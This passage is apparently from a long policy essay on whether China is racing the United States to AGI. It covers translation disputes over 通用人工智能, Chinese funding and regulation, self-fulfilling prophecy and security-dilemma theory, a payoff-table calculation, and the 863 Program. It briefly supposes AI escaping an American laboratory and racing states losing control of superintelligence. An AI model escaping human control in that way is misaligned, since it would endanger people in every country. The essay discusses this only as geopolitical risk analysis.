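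The Chinese word 通用 can mean "general" or "for common use". The 2017 plan also uses it to describe general-purpose chips, and the first English translators took it in that sense. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the research topic as "common AI" models. DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University, translates Chinese technology policy, and its translators included several specialists in the subject. They apparently saw no reason to use the term AGI. Chan and Johnson, writing after ChatGPT's release, translate the same words differently.

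| Chinese wording | Source | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | 2017 plan | "common AI" (DigiChina); "general artificial intelligence" (Johnson); "AGI" (Chan) |
| 通用人工智能 | Politburo, April 2023 | "artificial general intelligence" (Xinhua) |
| 占领先机、赢得优势 | Xi, April 2025 | "take the lead and gain an advantage" (CSIS translation); "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (Johnson); "achieving superiority in AI" (CSET, in summary) |

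In the last row, 先机 means an early or favourable opening, and nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". A reader who knows the American race writings could easily see their idea of a decisive lead in Johnson's version, though Xi did not express it.

Chinese scholars disagree about the term too. Yan Hongxiu says the 通 in 通用人工智能 (AGI) can mean either that a system is not confined to one field or that it resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou finds that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of AGI, and thinks promoters oversell it. Others, including Miao, Wang and colleagues in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (2024), use the Chinese and English terms as equivalents.

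The argument over the Politburo's sentence centres on an article published in the *People's Daily* a couple of months later. The Party often uses its newspapers to explain new phrases. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published a staged debate between a believer in a Chinese AGI race and a sceptic. The sceptic relies on the article because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI and describes general AI as still in its early stages. On this reading, the leadership meant systems that can do several different tasks.

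Chan makes the same argument, but the passage he translates supports his side less than he thinks. Its author also calls 通用人工智能 "strong AI" (强人工智能), meaning a system that can learn from one case and apply the lesson to others as a person does, and can solve unfamiliar problems creatively. That is more than software with many uses, and close to some Western definitions of AGI. The article's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, resembles the large models of 2023. The sceptics are more convincing when they note that the passage does not suggest AI will soon surpass people or give one country lasting dominance.

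Xinhua's wording is also evidence against the idea that Americans invented the AGI reading, although a news agency's translator does not decide what the Politburo meant. In a note dated the day of the meeting, a Chinese brokerage's analysts explained 通用人工智能 much as Johnson would, as AGI, meaning machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. But they then recommended seven fields to investors, including smart cars, smart homes and household appliances, which are the kind of practical conclusions Chan would expect.

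### The case that Beijing is not racing

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) calls the race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The ChinaTalk debate covers this case in the most detail and ends with a verdict for the sceptic who doubts that China is racing, especially on government policy.

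Much of the sceptic's evidence is about money. In its 2017 plan, Beijing promised a major national AI project, but ChinaTalk's sceptic puts the spending at only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 sentence on AGI, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects in that round aimed to build data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

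The state has since promised much more. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. The sceptic replies that the money will also pay for robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and small aircraft, and that state banks avoid risky bets. He also compares the total with Stargate, but Stargate is a private plan, so the comparison reflects the wealth of the American AI industry more than what either government wants. The ministry's funding round is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because officials decided how much an AGI programme was worth.

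Chinese regulators have also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before it could offer it to everyone. A government that thought a few months could decide the balance of power would probably not have kept its leading companies waiting. A cautious government may still believe in AGI, however, since Chinese scientists who fear losing control of AI must think that very powerful systems are possible.

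Chan suggests why Beijing might see AI differently from Washington. He thinks the Chinese are less sure that today's methods will lead to AGI, and that they don't expect the first country to get there to keep its lead. He quotes Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, on how quickly Chinese teams copy and improve a method once someone else has shown that it works. Finally, he thinks officials see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and no country won a race for the internet. AI Plus closely resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015.

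The comparison with Internet Plus is Chan's best argument, because it rests on what officials did. His evidence for the other two reasons is weaker. Much of it comes from company scientists and founders, but he begins his article by asking why these people talk constantly about AGI while officials do not. If the two groups think differently about the goal, the government may not share Yao's confidence about catching up.

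It is also hard to tell whether Chinese companies are forgoing giant AI clusters by choice or necessity. The believer in the ChinaTalk debate thinks they would build them if American export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic blames a lack of conviction, because China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small and often idle data centres.

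Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) gives more weight to the shortage of computing power. In this account, Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible to match American computing power. The four largest American cloud companies had announced about $650 billion of AI spending for the year. But Beijing also chose to give up some computing power that Chinese laboratories could have had. Brookings reports that it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington relaxed its controls, in order to protect China's own chip industry.

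### The case that AGI is already in the plans

Johnson thinks the Party wants both AI applications and AGI, and that it is a mistake to treat them as competing goals. In his account, the wide use of AI brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs give China control of the core technology and open a way to AGI. A programme such as AI Plus would then be the applications half of the Party's strategy.

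His best evidence comes from institutes and local governments. Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science and education ministries. In May 2023 the city adopted measures to promote general AI. They covered shared computing power and training data, platforms for evaluating general AI, and research into new paths to it through brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Anhui province has a three-year plan for general AI, and a competition there attracted more than 300 teams. Shanghai started a programme in April 2025 that covers five subfields, including brain-inspired and embodied AI.

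These programmes are real, and some go well beyond chatbots. But Chan finds that the local documents use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. ChinaTalk's sceptic points to the applications listed in the documents' details, such as healthcare, city management and self-driving cars. A local official who wanted a new data centre in 2023 also had good reason to link it to AGI, which was a fashionable term.

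Johnson's reading of the national documents is less convincing. He writes that in 2017 the State Council defined the new generation of AI to include general AI, but the phrase he quotes is the single research topic in the box. He later writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which contradicts his own quotation.

He also thinks AGI had become part of national industrial strategy after a meeting of the industry ministry in June 2025. But the words he quotes are 通用大模型 (general large models), which the officials contrasted with models built for a single industry, so 通用 clearly means general-purpose there. From AI Plus he cites agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, which he calls "AGI-adjacent" or "applied AGI". He treats a statement by Alibaba's Eddie Wu that AGI is now a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state believes. He leaves out the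 Politburo's sentence of April 2023, which would have supported his view better than any of these.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, make a different argument, which depends less on official vocabulary. Their work with colleagues covers research on routes to general AI that Americans tend to overlook. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* follows three fields in the 2017 plan: conventional computing approaches, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. The plan includes a programme on brain-inspired computing, which covers perception, learning, memory and reasoning. If one of these routes worked, comparing how many chips each country uses to train language models would measure the wrong thing.

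CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems helps China advance towards general AI. It reports that planners in Wuhan expected the city's computing centres to reach a total capacity of 30 exaflops in 2025. Some people in Chinese laboratories think similarly about real-world exposure. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Zhang wants to build a "brain", give it hands and feet, and use the results of its actions to train it further, in a continuous loop.

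This is a serious answer to the sceptics. If general intelligence has to come from acting in the world, factory robots produce training data as well as goods, so the government's interest in applications is not evidence that it lacks interest in AGI. Brookings reports that the latest five-year plan makes embodied AI a target industry, which Zhang could see as support for his route.

But without evidence of motive, almost any automated warehouse could count as AGI research under this argument. Officials have an ordinary economic reason to want robots, so the claim that they are pursuing AGI this way needs more support, such as funding rules that require general abilities, or factory data that goes back to laboratories building general systems. The work of institutes like Zhu's provides that kind of support, but it does not show how much the leadership expects from that work.

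CSET's analysts also argue that the drafters' goal of a first-mover advantage (先发优势) implies an ever-widening gap between China and its rivals, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. Aschenbrenner relies on the same mechanism in *Situational Awareness*. The 2017 plan uses the phrase in two general passages about innovation, and neither mentions AI that improves itself.

### What the two sides disagree about

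Part of the disagreement is about definitions. ChinaTalk's test is whether Chinese leaders believe that AI will surpass people in essentially all cognitive fields within years rather than decades. Johnson asks whether the state is working towards AI that can generalise, and sets no date. Beijing could easily meet Johnson's test without meeting ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk also uses "race" to mean a sprint whose winner gains an advantage the loser cannot overcome, while Johnson describes a long contest between political systems. Johnson does not cite a central AGI project with its own budget, or a deadline for China to reach AGI, and the sceptics do not deny that the state supports research on general models.

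The two sides also disagree about how common talk of AGI is in Chinese industry. Brookings treats the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart. Chan quotes the heads of those two companies and of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and finds such talk common. He thinks this makes official silence on AGI more puzzling, whereas Johnson treats the companies as part of a state-directed system.

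Chinese AI founders had their own reasons to aim for AGI, but they also have ties to the state. ChinaTalk reports that several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang that year and discussed the government's annual work report with Li. ChinaTalk's sceptic found that the finished report mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers, the wide application of large models and the AI+ initiative, which had been there the year before. If Liang asked for help with AGI, he did not get a public commitment.

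The hardest disagreement to settle is over what it means when officials don't mention AGI. Johnson writes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo presupposed an ambition for AGI even though Xi did not use the term. If a speech without the term can show the ambition, hardly any speech could be evidence against it. Sceptics can likewise discount speeches that do use the term by translating it as general-purpose AI. Spending and the control of computing power are therefore better evidence than vocabulary.

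Gao Wen, a scientist who directs the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and once briefed Xi on AI, holds both sets of ideas. His article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the *People's Daily* in February 2025, in a series on studying Xi's thought. In it, according to a repost on the Chinese site Laoyaoba, he called AI the strategic commanding height of competition between great powers (大国竞争的战略制高点). ChinaTalk's believer quotes his view that the world is moving from weak to strong AI. But Gao also described AI as a typical general-purpose technology and expected it to improve factories and create new industries.

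Gao's position is close to that of the national documents. Beijing is competing with the United States over AI as a whole and supports research on general AI as part of that effort. In its public plans, competing mainly means mastering the technology, becoming independent of foreign suppliers and using AI everywhere. This also fits Lu Chuanying's description of separate American and Chinese paths to AGI.

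The main elements of Beijing's policy were in place before Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. The State Council called for a first-mover advantage in 2017, the Beijing institute opened in 2020, and the Politburo endorsed the development of general AI in 2023, so none of these can be a response to the American essays of 2024 and later.

### Could the race be secret?

Chan considers whether Beijing might be hiding an AGI programme, as a government might if it thought AGI would decide the balance of power. He points out that Chinese officials and state institutes use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) openly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed AGI in a January 2026 report. If Beijing wanted to hide its interest, he argues, it would also stop company founders from talking about AGI. This is only mildly reassuring,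 because a state can hide a laboratory without banning a widely used term.

His better argument is that outsiders could see signs of a national sprint in chip imports, the control of computing power and the openness of Chinese models. A government in a hurry would buy as many Nvidia chips as it could, but Beijing has restricted them. Such a government would probably also take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Instead, the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, is slowly linking scattered data centres into a national network, which its head describes as a long-term project. A hurried government would also keep its best models secret, but Beijing promotes open ones.

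The chip test is the least reliable of these. Limits on American chips are evidence against a sprint of a year or two, when every imported chip would help. But a government preparing for a contest of ten or twenty years might also restrict them because it expected Washington to cut off the supply again, so the limits would fit Johnson's long contest as well as Chan's indifference. Control of computing power is a better test because taking over company data centres would be disruptive and hard to conceal, though it would miss a project built with new machines at a military site.

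The openness of models is the sign most likely to change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where Xi again praised open source and presented AI as a public good. Lab leaders there said the government was not pressing them to close their models. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, and Asia Society's analysts suspect the commitment to openness is less durable than the labs believe. Such restrictions could protect a commercial advantage as well as a strategic one, so they would be stronger evidence of a race if ministries also began to gather the companies' chips into a few central projects. Neither Chan nor ChinaTalk had found any sign of that when they wrote.

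## How could an American scenario make itself come true?

Several Western scholars fear that even if Beijing is not sprinting to AGI, American texts about a Chinese sprint could help start one. Chinese officials might take the texts as a statement of American plans and begin racing in response, and Americans could then cite the Chinese effort as proof that the texts were right. Each step is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

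### Prophecies, spirals and mirrors

The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He defined it as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make the account true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, its customers hurry to take out their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw their money has good reason to do the same. Merton added that the prophet will afterwards cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

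An American scenario can make itself come true only if it is false when it is written. If Chinese leaders were secretly racing to AGI in 2024, American writers who said so were describing the race and could at most have sped it up. The charge of self-fulfillment also applies only to the strong claim that China is sprinting for AGI because the winner will dominate the loser for good. The weaker claim, that the two countries compete over AI, was true before any of the five main race writings came out.

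Governments can mislead each other in a similar way. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a security dilemma can become a spiral. Each government knows its own intentions are defensive and assumes the other knows this too. It therefore sees the other's countermeasures as aggression and arms further, which confirms the other's fears.

Jervis contrasted the spiral with the case that deterrence advocates have in mind, in which the rival really is aggressive and will exploit any weakness. Reassurance calms a frightened government but tempts an aggressive one, while threats restrain an aggressive government but alarm a frightened one. Aschenbrenner reasons as if China were aggressive. His critics think it may be frightened, or could become so, and Washington has to choose a policy without knowing who is right.

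Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet the second condition. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree with Cai Cuihong that governments cannot easily measure a rival's AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a paper included in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), note that civilian and military uses of AI are often technically identical. A data centre built for chatbots could serve a weapons programme. A Chinese analyst who wants to know what Washington intends can therefore learn little from hardware and has more reason to study what Americans write.

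The first condition is more doubtful. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep systems off networks. But Karl Mueller, also a contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. The race writings matter here because their authors tell readers that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage.

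Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks the way one does, can distort judgment on both sides. Transformer complains that American policymakers have projected their own fears and hopes about AGI onto China. Chinese readers used to newspapers and think tanks that answer to a ruling party might easily make the same kind of mistake and overestimate the official standing of an American essay, much as Li and Yang exaggerated the American government's role in Stargate.

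### Who makes the charge

The worry is older than the writings of 2024. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of an actual one, such as careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the talk partly reflected real changes, including the ambitious goals China had just announced. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation.

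Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has since become blunter. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2026 book chapter in which he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer reports that he considers the story a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he adds that there is a race among American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage making the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the main competitors for AGI are mostly based in the United States.

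Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" goes a little too far. In 2023 Zhu Songchun made a Chinese race argument when he called for China to give AGI the priority it once gave the atomic bomb, though he did not claim that the winner would dominate the world. "Fiction" better describes the strong version of the story, in which the Chinese state is already racing to build AGI.

Contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also warn that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling and narrow the choices politicians think they have. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had earlier denied, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race was under way, though they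 accepted that some people seemed to believe in one.

There are fewer of these critics than the list of titles suggests, and several have worked together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the "triple risk" paper with a third co-author, and Transformer's article came from a research project that its writer shared with Ó hÉigeartaigh. More importantly, the critics argue about what could happen but document no Chinese decision that an American text caused. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 magazine essay by Grace Werner for their sentence about Beijing feeling compelled to race.

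### From an essay to a Chinese decision

The loop begins when Chinese analysts take a published description of a race as a sign of what the American government intends. This happens, but less often than the critics' argument requires. Qi Haotian read Sam Altman's opinion piece this way, but most Chinese specialists work from official documents, and the websites that cover the best-known essays often cut the parts about China.

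Next, someone has to tell officials. Scholars and company researchers who advise ministries could do so, but neither study of the Chinese coverage showed any article reaching an official.

People who warn officials about a threat from abroad may also benefit from doing so. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the American think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get things done in Washington. Rendall and colleagues see a familiar pattern in the American lobbying, in which groups with special access to information and something to gain exaggerate a foreign threat. A Chinese institute that wants a larger budget could use an alarming American essay in the same way. If it did, officials would hear about the essay's most aggressive passages more often than about the warnings beside them.

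Then Beijing needs a strong enough motive to change course in response to what it has heard. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official perceptions agree that experts there see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. He says they regard the competition as gradual and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as the power of the best models. He thinks this could change if a single clear threshold appeared on the road to superintelligence and forced leaders to confront the possibility of defeat. Mazarr is summarising other people's reports, and such reports rarely capture the views of the top leadership. But if he is right, this is currently the step in the loop least likely to happen.

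A race text might also affect Chinese policy by weakening people who want to slow down. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, she recalled, a Chinese participant said the plan, with its opening line about a race, made it very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark about an official document, passed on by an American critic of race talk, but it is the most direct report of this effect. It suggests that a race text might first cause advocates of caution to lose an argument inside a ministry, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

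Finally, Americans cite what China did as proof of the race, and this step depends little on the others. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was a private company's work, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that the president had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

Americans can read even Chinese support for caution as proof of hostility. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an industry-funded advocacy group, then claimed that a coordinated Chinese propaganda effort was trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were falling for it. Someone who reasons this way can treat both a Chinese push for AGI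 and a Chinese call for restraint as moves in the race, so Chinese behaviour could hardly convince them that there is no race.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies arguing that the state should impose as few rules as possible on its own developers, because outrunning the rival matters most. In 2024, for example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The article calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it also reduces international agreements to statements of principle. With fewer rules, American developers could cut corners as if they were in a race with China, whatever Beijing did.

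### An illustrative calculation

An example shows when a text could change a decision. Suppose Chinese leaders must choose between holding back and racing to AGI without knowing what the United States will do. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how good each outcome is for China. The same table applies to the United States with the roles reversed.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
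|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **China races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, because each avoids the cost and danger of a race. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races.

Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will race. On average, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Holding back is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, or when p is below one third.

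Say Beijing starts with p = 0.25. Holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so China holds back. Then a former employee of an American laboratory publishes an essay that calls for a race. How far this should move p depends on how much more likely such an essay is if the government plans to race than if it doesn't. A private author might publish one in either case, so suppose it is only 1.2 times as likely. The odds of an American race then rise from 0.33 to 0.40, which makes p about 0.29, and China still holds back.

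Now suppose an official body recommends a race, and Beijing thinks such a recommendation is twice as likely if the government intends to race as if it does not. The odds double to 0.67 and p rises to 0.40. Racing is now worth 2.6 and holding back 2.4, so China races. A factor of two may be too high for an advisory body such as the US-China Commission, but it seems reasonable for a plan the White House issued itself.

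Anything that multiplies the original odds by more than 1.5 would change the choice. Three essays that each multiplied the odds by 1.2 would together be enough, raising p to about 0.37, but only if Beijing treated them as independent evidence. The American writers drew on a common stock of ideas and sometimes on each other's work, so a careful analyst would count their essays as fewer than three pieces of evidence. A single essay by a private author would be enough if other events, perhaps export controls, had already raised p to 0.30.

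The example has two stable outcomes, as Merton's bank does. If each country expects the other to hold back, both hold back and each gets 4. If each expects a race, both race and each gets 2. A forecast of a race could move them from the first outcome to the second. Once China started racing, Americans would raise their own estimate and race too, and the forecast would look correct.

A text can also change how Beijing values the outcomes. Each row below starts from the original numbers and changes only the values shown.

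| What Beijing comes to believe | Changed value | China holds back if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | none | below 1/3 |
| Losing the race would be a disaster | being outraced is worth −2 | below 1/5 |
| China could catch up soon after an American breakthrough | being outraced is worth 1.5 | below 2/3 |
| A sole winner would gain lasting dominance | racing alone is worth 5 | never enough: it always races |
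| Two racing countries would probably lose control of AI | both racing is worth −1 | any value: it never races |

Private writers have more influence in the second row than they did in the calculation about intentions. Aschenbrenner has no authority to say what Washington plans, but he can persuade a reader that losing would be a disaster. That alone would lower the threshold from one third to one fifth and tip a government that still thought p was 0.25 into racing. The fourth row is worse, because assurances about American intentions would make no difference. If Beijing believed that whichever country reached superintelligence alone would dominate the other, it would race whatever it expected the Americans to do.

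The example simplifies by treating a government as one person who chooses once. Real governments can build up gradually, watch the other side and change their minds, so one mistaken judgment need not lead to a full race. But small steps can be harder to reverse than they look, especially if each side responds to the other's.

### Does Beijing watch what Washington does instead?

The most obvious reply to the critics is that Beijing responds to American actions, whether or not it reads American essays. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which Washington takes stronger measures to hold back Chinese AI, and a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly even around Taiwan. Government measures alone drive this version of Jervis's spiral. Hass (2026), in the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*,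 also sees reasons for Chinese policymakers to work harder towards a self-reliant chip industry. Export controls would give them those reasons even if nobody in America had ever written about AGI.

This reply fits what most of the Chinese strategists say about their own fears, but it doesn't explain why Washington took those actions. Paul Triolo says in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China reaching AGI first, which led to the chip controls of October 2022. If so, the idea of an AGI race had already shaped the action that Beijing resented most. The controls came 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay, so this is evidence about the idea, not the later texts. But it shows a second route around the loop, in which a race text changes American policy and Beijing reacts to the policy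 without any Chinese official having read the text.

Actions are also hard to interpret. Washington might limit chip sales to keep advanced weapons out of Chinese hands or to keep its lead permanently. Texts help a foreign analyst choose between these explanations, and Aschenbrenner's proposal to win first and then offer Beijing a deal supports the second.

However, Rendall and colleagues take the recent, repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. An analyst who watched only American actions should have lowered the estimate of p each time Washington loosened the controls.

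### Would China race anyway?

Another reply is that Chinese leaders will notice AGI without help from American essayists, which fits Aschenbrenner's own prediction. A machine that did the work of a thousand engineers would probably matter more than any essay. Chinese companies also follow American research closely and would report such a breakthrough quickly.

But a government can notice AGI without deciding to race for it. One that shared Yao Shunyu's confidence that Chinese teams can catch up would be in the third row of the table, and would hold back until it thought an American race was more likely than not by some margin. It might change its mind if it came to believe that the Americans would use their first months with AGI to lock in their advantage. The essays discuss such intentions, which can't be inferred from a new model's test scores.

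Even if a race is inevitable once AGI is close, a text could still matter by starting it several years earlier, when both countries know little about how to build such systems safely. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to cut the time for safety research and to make the two countries less willing to work on it together. A race that began in 2026 could therefore end differently from one that began in 2032.

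### What the scenario writers can say for themselves

Aschenbrenner considers the dangers of a race. His chapter on China opens by asking whether the free world can keep its lead, and then whether "we" will "manage to avoid self-destruction along the way". He thinks the danger of self-destruction comes from the technology and from a close contest. His answer to both questions is a large American lead, which Chinese leaders would have reason to fear.

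He assumes that China will race whatever he writes. If so, his essay can do no harm, because it cannot provoke a race that is already coming. But later events could not show that the assumption was wrong, because if Beijing raced in response to an American race, it would seem to confirm his prediction.

Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in his plan. He seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead, but they doubt the Trump administration would.

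Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a better defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI 2027 predicts a race but does not endorse one. Everyone dies in the ending where America presses on, so a reader who takes the scenario seriously should want to avoid it. People who expect a disaster also have a duty to say so, and a rule against forecasting a race would have forbidden this warning. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2040: Plan A", which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide pause.

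The scenario's happier ending is harder to defend to a Chinese reader. In one ending China dies with everyone else, and in the other it negotiates as the weaker party. Neither shows what China would gain by holding back from the start, the outcome worth 4 in the table. A reader in Beijing could accept the whole scenario and conclude that China should avoid being the side short of chips. A plan that gave China a reason to hold back would answer this objection better than a forecast can, if it became as widely known among Chinese readers as AI 2027.

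Sarah Kreps makes an argument that could defend these writers, though none of them has used it much. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could give everyone the same expectations. If so, a frank public essay about American aims might be safer than silence. But such an essay would reassure rivals only if the aims themselves were reassuring, and a programme like the Manhattan Project would hide much of the research progress that Kreps wants governments to see. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the problem, because rivals who hurry take risks with safety.

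### Could the texts spread caution?

The last and most hopeful reply comes from Duff, who sees the popularity of the four essays in China as a chance to spread caution about advanced AI there. The cuts he found give this some support, because editors who were probably protecting themselves may have turned texts about a race into texts about safety.

The last row of the table shows why that could matter. If Chinese leaders believed that two racing countries would probably lose control of their AI, so that a race was worse than being outraced, they would hold back even if they were certain the Americans were racing. Texts that spread this fear would work against a race even if they didn't improve Beijing's opinion of Washington.

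But an AI that escaped from an American laboratory would endanger China too, so fear of losing control lowers the value of being outraced as well as the value of a joint race. If a joint race is worth −1 and being outraced is worth −2, China holds back only when p is below one half. Whether the warnings prevent a race depends on whether leaders think a second racer adds more danger than it removes. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does, because competition leads developers to loosen their safety precautions. A Chinese official who trusted Chinese engineers more than American ones could disagree.

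An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. Both countries would bear the risk of extinction whoever raced, but only the winner would enjoy the prize, so each would ignore the risk. The table gives the same result if racing alone is worth 5, a joint race −1 and being outraced −2, because China then races whatever it expects the United States to do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly suggest, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials afraid of lagging behind might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

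A text may do less for caution than its authors hope if it tells readers both that superintelligence could kill everyone and that whoever owns it first could rule the world. Aschenbrenner's essay and AI 2027 each contain both messages. The Chinese versions that leave out the rivalry might do more for caution than the originals, but the officials who make national security decisions can read the originals.

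Warnings about AGI can also backfire by persuading people that it is close. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of the AI industry's claims, says he thinks predictions of imminent AGI were wrong and had a harmful influence. AI has advanced faster than many sceptics expected, but his point about influence does not depend on his forecast. Believing that AGI is close leads some readers to want a pause and others to want to build it first. Some Biden officials who believed it backed tighter controls on China.

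Rendall and colleagues suggest that states spread caution in a different way, by publishing methods that make AI systems safer. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that sharing safety research would also signal that Washington wanted cooperation. This signal could reach a government that pays little attention to essays, because it would be an action as well as a message.

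## Did earlier American programmes and reports change Chinese technology policy?

American plans have probably influenced Chinese technology policy at least twice. In 1986, three years after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Beijing launched the 863 Program, a broad state programme of high-technology research. In July 2017, nine months after the Obama White House began issuing reports on AI, Beijing published a national AI plan. Both times, Chinese scientists and officials already wanted much of what the new plans contained, and the American example seems mainly to have added urgency. In 2021 an American commission openly called for the United States to win the AI competition with China, but this had no visible effect on Chinese policy.

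A government may copy a foreign plan because its ideas are useful, or fear what the rival could do if the plan succeeds. Copying shows in a policy's content, such as the same research topics, while fear is more likely to show in rushed decisions and higher spending. Governments often do both, since officials tend to study most closely the rivals who worry them. But the feedback loop that critics of the race writings describe depends on fear.

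### Star Wars and the 863 Program

Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would develop defences against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space, and the press soon named the programme Star Wars. Zhan Xin's *美国“星球大战”计划与中国国防战略的转型* ("Star Wars and the Change in Chinese Defence Strategy", 2024) makes the most direct claim that the programme changed Chinese policy. Zhan writes that China first criticised Star Wars and opposed the spread of the arms race into space, but quickly changed its position when a group of scientists made a proposal to the leadership, and then launched the 863 Program.

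Liu (2019), in *863计划* ("The 863 Program"), describes the proposal that led to the programme for the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly. Wang Daheng, a specialist in optics, drafted it and revised it for more than a month. The nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and the space engineer Yang Jiachi signed it with him, and it reached Deng Xiaoping on 3 March 1986. The four men argued that high technology had become part of the competition between nations, that China could not buy real high technology abroad, and that a late start would leave it behind with little chance of catching up. Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. The programme is named after the year and month of the proposal.

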